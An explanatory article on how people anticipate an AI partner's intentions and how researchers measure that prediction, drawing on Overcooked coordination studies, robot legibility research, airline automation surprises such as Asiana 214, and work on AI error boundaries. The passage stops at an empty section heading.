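# Anticipating an AI partner's intentions, and how to measure whether people can predict what an AI will do

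## What it means to anticipate an AI partner's intentions

Anticipating an AI partner's intentions means working out what an AI system that shares a task with a person is trying to achieve, and predicting what it will do next. Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, treats this as part of situation awareness. A person with situation awareness perceives what is going on, understands what it means, and projects what will happen next. The concept is older than today's AI and developed in work on fighter pilots and military command. Much of the recent experimental work uses a cooking game called Overcooked.

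One of the game's kitchens is so small that the cooks easily collide. A person controls one cook and an AI controls the other. Suppose both cooks are heading for the same spot at the counter, where only one can stand. If the person has guessed where the AI cook is going, they can wait or go around. Otherwise the cooks block each other and neither can get any cooking done.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made the research version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* by reducing a commercial video game to onions, dishes and soup. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns 20 points for the team, so neither cook gains by beating the other. At every time step a cook can move up, down, left or right, wait, or "interact", which does whatever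 the square in front of the cook allows, such as dropping an onion into a pot. Two cooks cannot occupy the same square. In the version that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used for *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, two cooks who try to enter the same square at once both stay where they are, and a game lasts 400 steps, or 80 seconds. Researchers still use the game. In *CooT* (2025), a study of AI agents that learn to coordinate with new partners, people played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

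"Partner" here means only that the AI and the person work on the same task and that what each one does affects the other. Some researchers object to warmer terms. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertools" to "teammates", because users may expect more of a teammate than the machine can deliver. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a chapter in a National Academies report on military uses of AI, keeps the team metaphor. It argues that interdependence makes a team and that calling an AI a teammate does not make it a person's equal. The problem of prediction is the same on either view, because the person still has to know what the AI will do next.

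### Three levels of situation awareness

The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley, who first put the concept forward. As the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) quotes her 1988 wording, level 1 is the perception of elements in the environment, level 2 the comprehension of their meaning, and level 3 the projection of their status in the near future. (The phrase also names a language model's knowledge of its own circumstances, for instance whether it is undergoing a test, which is a different idea.)

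For the AI cook, level 1 is seeing that it holds an onion. Level 2 is understanding that it is heading for the pot. Level 3 is predicting that its next moves will be right, right, up. Wang and colleagues showed this kind of prediction on the player's screen as a trail of arrows ahead of the AI cook, and the player had to infer from the arrows which pot it was heading for.

An AI's intention spans the upper two levels. "It is heading for the pot" describes the present, but it matters only because of what it implies about the next few seconds. A person can identify an agent's goal correctly and still mispredict how it will move. Wang and colleagues found cases in recordings of their games where an agent was clearly on its way to the serving counter and had two reasonable routes. The same agent took the shortest path when nothing blocked it and another when a person stood in the way. Two agents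 that had learned by different methods took different routes from similar positions, and one of them chose the route the person was blocking, so a player who knew the goal could still have collided with either agent.

People can also predict an agent's moves without understanding why it makes them. Carroll and colleagues noticed that some of their agents, after picking up a soup in the small kitchen, always went right and then down to deliver it, even when a person was standing in the top right corner. People learned this during play and kept out of the way. Carroll and colleagues present this and their other remarks on playing style as speculation, not as measured results. A player who has learned the habit can predict the next two moves without knowing the reason for them, which is a small problem for the usual account, in which each level of awareness depends on the one below it. Knowing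 the habit could count as a minimal form of comprehension, but a study of whether people can identify the agent's goal would still measure something slightly different from a study of whether they can predict its next step.

### What the forecast is made from

People predict what an AI will do from a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) defines mental models as long-term knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. People deliberately keep these models simple, because a full account of a complicated machine would take too much effort to use. The models are also often wrong. Andrews and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Donald Norman, of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary. This does clear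 the calculator, but they are mistaken in believing that the extra presses are needed.

The National Academies chapter distinguishes a person's mental model, which is fairly stable, from their situation model, the picture of the present moment that they have to keep updating. A player needs both to see a collision coming. They have to know that the cook always goes right and then down, and also notice that it has just picked up a soup while they are standing in the corner. A wrong forecast therefore has at least two possible causes. The player may have misunderstood how the agent behaves, which practice with it would help correct, or may not have noticed that it was holding soup, in which case a clearer screen would help more.

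Mistaken models of newer systems can have worse consequences than a few extra key presses. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), describes a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software which files to leave out. If this natural assumption is false, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

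Sanchez and colleagues also rightly complain that researchers use the term "mental model" loosely. Studies treat it as interchangeable with "folk theory" or "sensemaking", and measure it through interviews, thinking aloud, free drawing, card sorting, comprehension scales and prediction tests, each of which assumes something different about what a mental model is. Even a careful method gives the researcher only a model of the user's model. The questions can also change the user's model. Andrews and colleagues point out that asking a driver how fast a car can accelerate suggests that acceleration matters. Researchers also disagree about how mental models change. Some hold that they develop gradually, others that people keep an old model until a new one replaces it. If the second view is right, a player's forecasts might stay poor for many games and then improve all at once.

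### What an AI's intention is

One objection to talking about an AI's intentions is that the AI may not have any. Most of the agents in these games are trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn points. The network learns a policy, which is a rule that takes in the current state of the kitchen and gives a probability for each of the six actions. The program picks one action, the kitchen changes, and the policy runs again. According to Wang and colleagues, such a model may output a single action at each time step and have no plan that a person could read. It may contain nothing that corresponds to an intention such as "take this onion to the pot".

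The usual reply is to define intention more loosely. For the purposes of joint work, an AI's intention is the goal or plan that best accounts for its future actions, with no claim about inner experience. An observer may ascribe a goal to any system, whatever its mechanism, if doing so improves the forecasts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance.

The ascription can be put as a piece of arithmetic. An observer starts with some idea of how likely each goal is, then asks how well each one would explain the moves so far:

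P(goal | moves) ∝ P(moves | goal) × P(goal)

In an example with invented numbers, an AI cook holding an onion is initially equally likely to be heading for the left pot or the right pot. A cook heading for the right pot steps right nine times in ten, while one heading for the left pot does so one time in ten, perhaps to get around an obstacle. After one step to the right, the probability that the cook is heading for the right pot is 0.9, and after two it is about 0.99. The observer can now forecast several further moves, including moves from squares where they have never seen this cook, whether or not the AI has a stored plan.

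Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that an outsider can predict an agent's actions without seeing its internal workings. They trained a second neural network purely on records of an agent's past games, gave it the last ten steps of play, and had it predict the agent's next three actions. In games with people, it got between 60 and 87 percent of the actions right, depending on the agent and the kitchen. This answers half of the objection, since it shows that behaviour can be predictable even when there is no readable plan. It does not show that prediction works because of goals, since the network predicted only actions. The argument for using goals rests on the limits of people, who cannot absorb half a million steps of recorded play and need something shorter to reason with.

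Ascribing a goal to a system helps people predict its behavior only so far as the system pursues that goal sensibly. In a game kitchen with two pots, Carroll and colleagues saw that agents trained by playing with copies of themselves used the top pot and ignored the bottom one. When the person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. Anyone who assumed its goal was to serve as many soups as possible, which is what its training rewarded, would have expected it to come and help. The rule "it only uses the top pot" predicts the agent's behavior better than that goal does. An ascribed intention is therefore a hypothesis, useful in the situations where its predictions hold up.

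An AI's goal may also change over time. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the three levels to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out long sequences of actions with tools. They argue that such a system's course of action can change during the work, and that what governs its behaviour can change between sessions, as its maker updates the model or as its memory of the user grows. An Overcooked agent, by contrast, keeps the same policy from day to day. Lou and colleagues offer an argument here rather than an experiment, but if they are right, a description of an AI's intentions should specify when it applies.

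### Predictable, predicted, and felt to be predictable

This literature uses similar names for three different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. Predictability is how well anyone could forecast the AI's behaviour from the available information. Prediction accuracy is how often a particular person's forecasts are right. Perceived predictability is how well that person believes they can forecast the AI's behaviour. Rating scales measure this belief.

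How predictable an AI is depends partly on its setting. An agent's next moves depend partly on what its partner does, and Wang and colleagues note that no forecaster can reach 100 percent accuracy when the partner behaves unpredictably. In the most complicated of their kitchens, their network predicted the same agent's actions 76 percent of the time when its partner was another AI and 60 percent of the time when its partner was a person. Some of the drop was probably due to the network, which had learned only from games between AIs, while people got the agent into positions that weren't in its training data. One forecaster's accuracy therefore shows only that an agent is at least that predictable, because a better forecaster might do better.

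The soup-carrying agent in the small kitchen shows how predictability, accuracy and perceived predictability can differ. It goes right and then down every time, so it is highly predictable. A newcomer standing in the top right corner might confidently assume that the AI cook will go round them, as a polite human cook would. Their forecast would be wrong on every delivery until they learned otherwise, so their accuracy would be close to zero. Asked after the first minute how well they could predict their partner, they might still give a high score, especially if they blamed the collisions on bad luck. A study that recorded only this score, which measures perceived predictability, would count the newcomer as well informed.

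### Legibility and predictability

Robotics also distinguishes between guessing the goal from the movement and guessing the movement from the goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) formalized this distinction mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. In their example, a robot arm reaches for one of two nearby objects on a table. An observer who already knows the target expects the hand to move more or less directly to it, and a motion that matches this expectation is predictable. If the observer does not know the target, a direct path is a poor guide, because for most of its length it would suit either object. The motion is legible if the hand swings out to the far side of its target, away from the other object, because the observer can then infer the goal early. An observer who already knew the goal would find this motion odd.

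Both inferences assume that the robot acts efficiently, so a detour needs explaining. To predict the motion, the observer looks for the most efficient path to a known goal. To infer the goal, they ask which goal would make the path so far look most efficient. A legible step is one that is much more likely under one goal than under the other. In the example of the two pots, an upward step that suits both equally doesn't help the observer tell which one the robot is reaching for. Dragan and colleagues concluded from their model that predictability and legibility can contradict each other, and their experiments supported this.

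Exaggerating a robot's motion also has limits. In a companion paper, *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa used a program that conveyed a robot's goal by bending its path away from what observers would expect, with a constraint on how far the path could stray. Legibility, as they measured it in novice users, increased within that constraint, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

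"Predictable" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, where it covers any behaviour that someone can forecast. The distinction matters because a person working with an AI alternates between predicting its route to a known goal and inferring its goal from its movements. When an AI cook is holding soup, it has one sensible place to go, so the person only has to predict its route. When its hands are empty, it may be going for an onion or a dish, and the person has to infer which from its first steps. Someone who is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the other.

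### Construct or folk label

Some human factors researchers do not accept that situation awareness is a scientific concept. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that their field tends to present everyday notions about the mind as explanations. Their example was complacency, the drop in attention that supposedly occurs when automation is reliable. They said such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure. They also said the models cannot be falsified and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. The same criticism can apply to situation awareness. If an investigator explains a crash by the pilot's loss of situation awareness, and the only evidence for the loss is the crash, nothing could have counted against the explanation.

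Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that these constructs are falsifiable and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, with help from computational models. They also insisted that the constructs are distinct from performance. This seems the most important part of their reply because it answers the charge of circularity. If a person can be well aware of the situation and still perform badly, then awareness is not just another name for performance. Researchers were still publishing papers disputing the matter in 2015.

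The reply is stronger for forecasts of an AI partner than for situation awareness as a whole. At the speed Wang and colleagues ran their game, "It will move right" can be marked true or false a fifth of a second later, without any theory of the mind. Marking forecasts this way also fits Dekker and Hollnagel's own recommendation to put less weight on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. Their complaint about labels still applies when a study gives a broad name to a narrower measure. After each game, Wang and colleagues asked players to rate from 1 to 7 how far they could predict their AI teammate's intention. They reported the answers as situational awareness, although this single question measured only perceived predictability.

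## Why safe and efficient joint work depends on prediction

A person working with a machine cannot watch all of it all the time, so they look where they expect something to happen. If they expect the wrong thing, the machine's next action catches them unprepared and probably looking elsewhere. Flight-deck researchers described this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when airliners began to carry computers that could fly most of a route by themselves. Those computers followed fixed rules and did not learn, but they acted on their own within a task they shared with the pilots.

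### Automation surprises and mode errors

This research centres on the flight management system, a computer that steers an airliner along a path the pilots have entered. It has modes, which are settings that change what an input does or what a reading means. In one aircraft, pilots entered both the rate and the angle of descent through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. The mode determined which one the aircraft followed. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as doing what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Their term for the skill that prevents such errors is mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

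Early research on mode errors concerned devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user presses a key. A flight management system can also change modes without a command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed leaves the permitted range. A pilot can therefore get into trouble by doing nothing. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the pilot did not expect, or fails to do something the pilot expected.

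Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline whether the automation still surprised them, and about two thirds of those who answered agreed that it did. Agreement was 72 percent among pilots who had never flown another computerised cockpit and 42 percent among those who had. These percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general, because only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply. The pilots' descriptions of what surprised them are more useful. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the descent path that the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

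One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The autopilot and automatic navigation were on, but the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started down. By the time the crew had worked out why, they were past that point and their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The missed entry was a trivial mistake, and most of the trouble came from the time the crew took to understand why the aircraft had not descended.

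Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots fly a mission in a simulator, with events chosen to reveal what the pilots knew about the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 65 percent did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. A few of the pilots who got it wrong could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but had not used it during the takeoff. The pilots were also poor at predicting the automation, and only five of the 20 knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing, would be available.

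Sarter and Woods argue that pilots have to predict mode changes in order to look at the right indication at the right time. Watching the mode display continuously would also prevent surprises, but it is impractical. Little changes for long stretches of a flight, and during the approach, when modes change quickly, the pilot has many other things to do. Sarter and Woods interpret the 1990 crash at Bangalore as a failure to predict a mode change. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, which put the automation into a mode that left the engines at idle and ignored the altitude limits in the flight plan. The crew did not find out until ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilot expected no mode change and so may not have looked for one.

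*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in it, and having difficulty predicting what the machine will do. These correspond roughly to the three levels of situation awareness. A pilot who misses the mode label (the first level) is unlikely to predict the machine's behavior (the third).

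### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while trying to land at San Francisco International Airport. Three of its 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the proper approach path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed. The aircraft was below the target altitude the crew had set, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls speed. HOLD exists for convenience. Roger Cox, who led the flight operations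 side of the NTSB's accident investigation, explains that in older aircraft pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust thrust briefly. With HOLD, the autothrottle detects the pilot's hand on the levers and stops controlling thrust.

The pilot expected the autothrottle to keep protecting his speed. He told investigators he thought it was "always working", the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. The engines stayed at idle as he pitched the nose down, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the word HOLD. The instructor beside him had little reason to expect anything unusual, because the pilot had not called out his earlier mode selection and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps at the time.

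At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the right speed for the approach, but only because it was passing through that speed as it slowed down. The engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, which put it about 25 seconds from the ground. A rate of about 700 would have kept it on the path. Under the airline's procedures, either the idle engines or the descent rate should have made the crew abandon the landing. They recognised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not begin to climb away until they were below 100. According to the NTSB's accident presentation *Operational Factors*, the instructor said "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 110 knots. By then it could no longer climb in time.

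The NTSB concluded that the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation led him to switch off speed control unintentionally. Robert Sumwalt, a member of its board, rejected doubts about the crew's competence. *Asiana 214*, by the aviation news outlet AIN, reports his view that the pilot expected the aircraft to do something it wasn't designed to do, partly because of misleading training and unclear documentation. The system was hard to predict. On visual approaches, the airline's pilots had an informal habit of turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning one back on. The instructor followed this habit only loosely, and the two flight directors were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed and held 137 knots.

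The wrong forecast was only one of several causes. The NTSB also blamed the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing, and it counted fatigue and inadequate training among the contributing factors. A pilot who knew nothing about HOLD but kept checking the airspeed could have saved the aircraft. The forecast mattered because it made that check seem less necessary. The NTSB lists expectancy, reliance on automation, workload and fatigue as reasons the crew did not watch their speed closely enough.

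### Mutual predictability and the cost of waiting

A person who knows what a partner will do next can start their own part early. Otherwise they have to wait, stop to check, or go ahead and risk a collision. Most wrong predictions waste a little time and harm nobody.

Whether it pays to move early depends on how reliable the forecast is. Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, s the time saved by moving early on a right forecast, and c the time lost on a wrong one. Compared with waiting, moving early saves time on average when

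p × s > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (s + c)

If a right guess saves two seconds and a collision loses six, acting on a forecast saves time on average only if the forecast is right more than 75 percent of the time. Someone who improves from 60 to 70 percent accuracy therefore gains nothing, because waiting is still the better choice. If a wrong move could injure someone, the potential harm is so large that waiting is nearly always better.

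*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists mutual predictability as a basic requirement for joint work, along with a commitment to work together, the ability to redirect one another, and shared knowledge. Klein and colleagues argue that when tasks depend closely on each other, people can plan their own actions only if they can accurately predict what the others will do. Members of practised teams can predict each other because of shared knowledge and small habits they have developed together. Organisations with high staff turnover cannot rely on such habits, so they use fixed procedures to make strangers predictable to each other. The machine should also be able to predict the person.

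People often predict what colleagues will do by asking themselves what they would do in the same position. Klein and colleagues note that this usually fails with machines. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, for example, several pilots entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode that would follow it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. A human copilot would have understood that the pilots wanted to follow the new target.

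Predictability also takes time and effort, because partners have to signal their plans and monitor each other. Klein and colleagues expect each partner to limit this work for the others. An AI that announced every step would be easy to predict but tiresome to work with. An announcement is worth making only if it saves the person more time than it takes to read.

Klein and colleagues argue from experience with human teams and automation. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested part of the idea in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) by having people work on a physical task with a robot whose motion was functional, predictable or legible. Functional motion reached the goal and avoided collisions, without regard to how an observer would interpret it. The researchers took their definitions of predictable and legible motion from Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013). They measured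 how well the collaboration went and asked participants what they thought of it.

Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Functional motion could harm coordination, making the work less efficient and lowering participants' opinion of the collaboration. The robot still did its own part correctly with functional motion, so this is good evidence that a robot needs to do more than that to collaborate well.

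The advantage of legible over predictable motion makes sense if the collaborator does not yet know the robot's goal, because legible motion lets them infer it earlier and start their own part sooner. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of prediction, because the robot's path also changes which space it occupies, and this could help or hinder the person regardless of what they predict.

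### Predicting when the AI will be wrong

Many AI systems only give advice, and a person decides whether to take it. That person benefits most from predicting when the advice will be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong the AI's error boundary. They studied two properties of this boundary. It is parsimonious if a short rule describes it, and stochastic if the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on cases that look the same to the user. They also varied the task's dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case.

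Two hypothetical invoice-reading systems show why these properties matter. Both are 90 percent accurate. The first misreads every handwritten invoice and no others, so its user soon learns to read that tenth of the invoices themselves, which eliminates the errors. The second misreads one invoice in ten at random, so to catch 90 percent of the errors, its user has to check about 90 percent of the invoices. The first system is far more useful, although both would get the same score on an accuracy test.

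Bansal and colleagues ran controlled studies in which people made repeated decisions in an abstract task with advice from an AI. People formed a mental model of the AI more easily when its error boundary was simple and deterministic, and the boundary's properties also affected how well the person and the AI performed together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) goes further, concluding from this line of research that an AI that is highly accurate on its own can make a team perform worse if people cannot predict its behaviour.

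People's knowledge of an AI's errors can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) applies to AI the software engineering principle that a new version should not break what relied on the old one. An update can make an AI more accurate overall but introduce errors on cases it used to get right. The paper cites a 2018 news report that Tesla's over-the-air updates were changing its cars enough to confuse some owners.

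Suppose an AI gives correct advice on 80 out of 100 kinds of case, and its user has learned to handle the other 20 alone, without error. Together they get everything right. An update raises the AI's score to 90, but five of its ten remaining errors are on cases it used to get right. The user, who has no reason to change habits, still handles the original 20 and accepts the AI's advice on the rest, including the five new errors. The AI has improved from 80 to 90 percent, but the pair has dropped from 100 to 95. The new version gets 75 of the 80 kinds of case that the old version got right, or about 94 percent, and a developer could report this figure alongside the accuracy. Developers can also train the new version specifically to avoid new errors, though this may reduce its accuracy somewhat. In this example, the loss also shrinks as the user discovers the new errors, so frequent updates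 do more damage than rare ones.

These results are from 2019 and predate the current generation of AI. The abstract task also gave participants repeated decisions and prompt feedback, which make it easier to learn where a system fails. There is little newer evidence. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, studies the same problem and notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

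### Does better awareness bring better performance?

If prediction matters as much as the flight-deck research suggests, people with better situation awareness should perform better. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) tested this in a meta-analysis that pooled 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of situation awareness. On average, awareness correlated with performance at 0.26, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in measured awareness therefore account for roughly 7 percent of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). The average correlation for each measure was medium-sized or smaller.

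The spread of effects matters at least as much as the average. Bakdash and colleagues put the plausible range for an individual effect at −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness and performance are quite closely related in some settings and unrelated or slightly negatively related in others. Most of this variation remained unexplained. They concluded that improving people's awareness may not meaningfully improve their performance, and that the major theories of situation awareness may need revision.

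Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. The National Academies describe situation awareness as critical to performance and cite Endsley's count of 47 studies in which it predicted performance. The count shows that the relation appears in many fields, but it doesn't measure its strength. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), a critique of an earlier synthesis by Endsley, points out that selecting results for their statistical significance inflates the apparent effect. In a study of 20 people, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true correlation were 0.26, every such study that found a significant positive correlation would have overstated it.

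*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a more recent meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, so the disagreement may be more about how to describe the correlation than about its size.

These correlations don't show whether awareness causes good performance. Experienced people may be both more aware and better at the task. Good performance may also improve awareness, since a pilot whose approach is going smoothly has more time to look around and will answer more questions about the situation correctly.

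A weak correlation doesn't show that awareness is unimportant, either. Random measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. If 60 percent of the variation in awareness scores and 70 percent of the variation in performance scores were real and the rest were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.4 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.26. Thresholds also weaken correlations. In the waiting example, the person whose forecasts improved from 60 to 70 percent knew more about their partner but finished no sooner. The averages also cover awareness of whole situations, and an AI partner's next action is only one part of a situation.

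An experiment that changed only how well people can predict their partner would be better evidence. Experiments that change a robot's motion come close to this. Wang and colleagues came closer by displaying an AI cook's predicted moves on the screen, which gave players more information without changing the agent's policy.

### Where prediction adds little

How much two partners need to predict each other's actions depends on how closely those actions affect each other. Two cooks in a narrow kitchen need to know each other's next step. Someone whose AI assistant sorts invoices overnight needs to know which invoices it is likely to get wrong, but not the order in which it will sort them. Research on human teams also suggests that the benefit of prediction varies. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2023) pooled 107 studies of team cognition, the mental states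 that allow team members to anticipate each other and coordinate. Team cognition was more strongly related to performance in some teams than in others, depending partly on who was in the team.

A predictable partner can be a poor one. The Overcooked agents that used only the top pot were easy to predict once a player noticed the habit, but they left the soup in the bottom pot for the player to deal with. The player could plan around them but couldn't get them to help. For this reason, Klein and colleagues treat the ability to redirect a partner as a separate requirement.

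An AI that adjusts to its user's way of working may be more helpful, but it can also be harder to predict, because its past behaviour becomes a worse guide to what it will do next. Klein and colleagues warn that the more a system adapts on its own initiative, the more reluctant its operators may be to adapt to it. Users may then wait for the system to stop changing, while it keeps adapting to what they do in the meantime.

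## Choosing what people must predict and how to score it

To test whether people can predict an AI, researchers must choose a question whose answer they can check and decide what score counts as good. Both choices can change the conclusion. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) had people predict a system that answers questions about photographs. Newcomers did slightly better than a simple rule at predicting whether the system would answer correctly, but much worse than a simple rule at predicting what it would answer.

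### Five targets

| What people predict | Sample question | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will the cook step next? | The step it takes |
| Current goal | Which pot will it put this onion in? | The pot it uses |
| Success or failure on a case | Will the AI read this invoice correctly? | A check of its reading against the invoice |
| Response to a changed input | The AI approved this loan. Would it still do so if the applicant earned half as much? | A run of the AI on the changed application |
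| General disposition, such as caution | When someone blocks its way, does it usually wait or push past? | Its behaviour over many such encounters |

The next action is usually the easiest prediction to score. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, showed people 20 steps of a character's movement around a grid of walls and coloured blocks, and had them predict its next five actions. In one study a person controlled the character, and in another a short computer program did.

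Predictions about goals are harder to score, because a trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to a goal. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the agent a goal. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), a participant and an AI agent moved in separate environments, and the participant earned a bonus only by reaching the same goal as the agent, either a red star or a green triangle. People inferred the agent's goal correctly 59.37 percent of the time. Random guesses would have been right 50 percent of the time if the two goals were equally common. If the network wasn't assigned a goal, experimenters can ask people to predict an outcome instead, such as which pot an onion ends up in.

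Researchers can show participants an input, the AI's output and an edited version of the input, then ask them to predict the new output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call this counterfactual simulation, as opposed to forward simulation, in which the person predicts the output for an entirely new input. An earlier proposal had people edit the input themselves until they thought the output would change. Hase and Bansal preferred ready-made edits because they make it easier to collect many answers.

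Few studies ask people directly about an agent's dispositions. The closest is perhaps *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), in which a program tried to infer from people's movements what kind of agent they believed they were walking past. The agent could be stationary, heading to a fixed goal, moving at random or chasing them. The program did better than chance, but it often confused the two types that are safe to pass closely (stationary and goal-directed) with each other, and did the same with the two that are not (random and chasing). People's movements may therefore have revealed a general judgement about safety more clearly than a belief about the exact type. A researcher who asks people whether an agent is "cautious" needs to define the word so that behaviour can confirm or refute their answer, for instance as giving way in at least eight of ten near-collisions.

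### Good at one target, poor at another

A player who has learned that the Overcooked agent carries soup right and then down can predict its next action, but may not know what it would do if someone moved the serving counter. Conversely, someone who knows that an invoice reader fails on handwriting can predict when it will fail, but not what wrong amount it will produce.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found a similar gap between groups. They used seven questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "What time is it?", each paired with 100 photographs. Newcomers who predicted whether the system would succeed or fail were right 62.66 percent of the time, while always predicting success would have been right 58.29 percent of the time. Newcomers who had to pick the system's exact answer from its vocabulary of 1,000 were right 21.27 percent of the time, while always naming its most common answer to that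 question would have been right 31.43 percent of the time. People who saw the correct result after each of 50 practice examples then scored about 76 percent on the first task and 51 percent on the second. Only 28 people took part, and each did only one of the tasks, so the figures don't show how a person's skill at one relates to their skill at the other.

Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted the AI's output on 69.7 percent of new cases and 63.1 percent of edited ones before seeing any explanations. Explanations that compared each case with a similar earlier one raised accuracy on the edited cases by 9.5 percentage points but lowered it on the new ones by 2.6. These results don't establish that the explanations taught one skill and not the other. The margin of error on each change was around nine points, so the margin on the 12-point difference between them was about 13 if the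 two estimates were independent.

How well people score also depends on the kind of behaviour they must predict. Jha and colleagues compared people with a program that predicts what a character will do by writing short pieces of code to explain its movements. The program did better than people on some repetitive routines, such as moving up where possible and otherwise down, but people did better when the character was gathering all the pink blocks in a corner. A test made up mostly of repetitive movement would not have shown what people were good at.

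### Time horizon and level of detail

In Wang and colleagues' Overcooked games, each step lasted a fifth of a second, too short for a player to act on a forecast of the next step. A player who needs a second to get out of the way needs a forecast five steps ahead. Longer forecasts are harder because errors accumulate. If someone predicts each step correctly 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, they get all five right only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The researcher therefore has to say whether they are scoring single steps or whole sequences. The AI also has more time to react to its partner over a longer horizon, which lowers the best score anyone could reach.

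How much detail people must predict is a similar choice, and it usually depends on what they need to know for their own part of the work. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a news-summarising model that explains that a summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that its summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but cannot predict the wording. If a test required the exact wording, the model would seem unpredictable even if readers could say what every summary would contain.

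A coarse question may also test a different skill from a fine one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained some participants on groups of 4 to 16 photographs for which the system had given the same answer. This made the answer easier to guess, and these participants were right 68.7 percent of the time during training, compared with 49.3 percent for those who trained on single photographs. When everyone then predicted answers for single photographs, those who had trained on groups were right 41.6 percent of the time and the others 51.1 percent. The researchers think that looking for what the photographs had in common kept people from noticing what mattered in each one.

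### Finding the right answer

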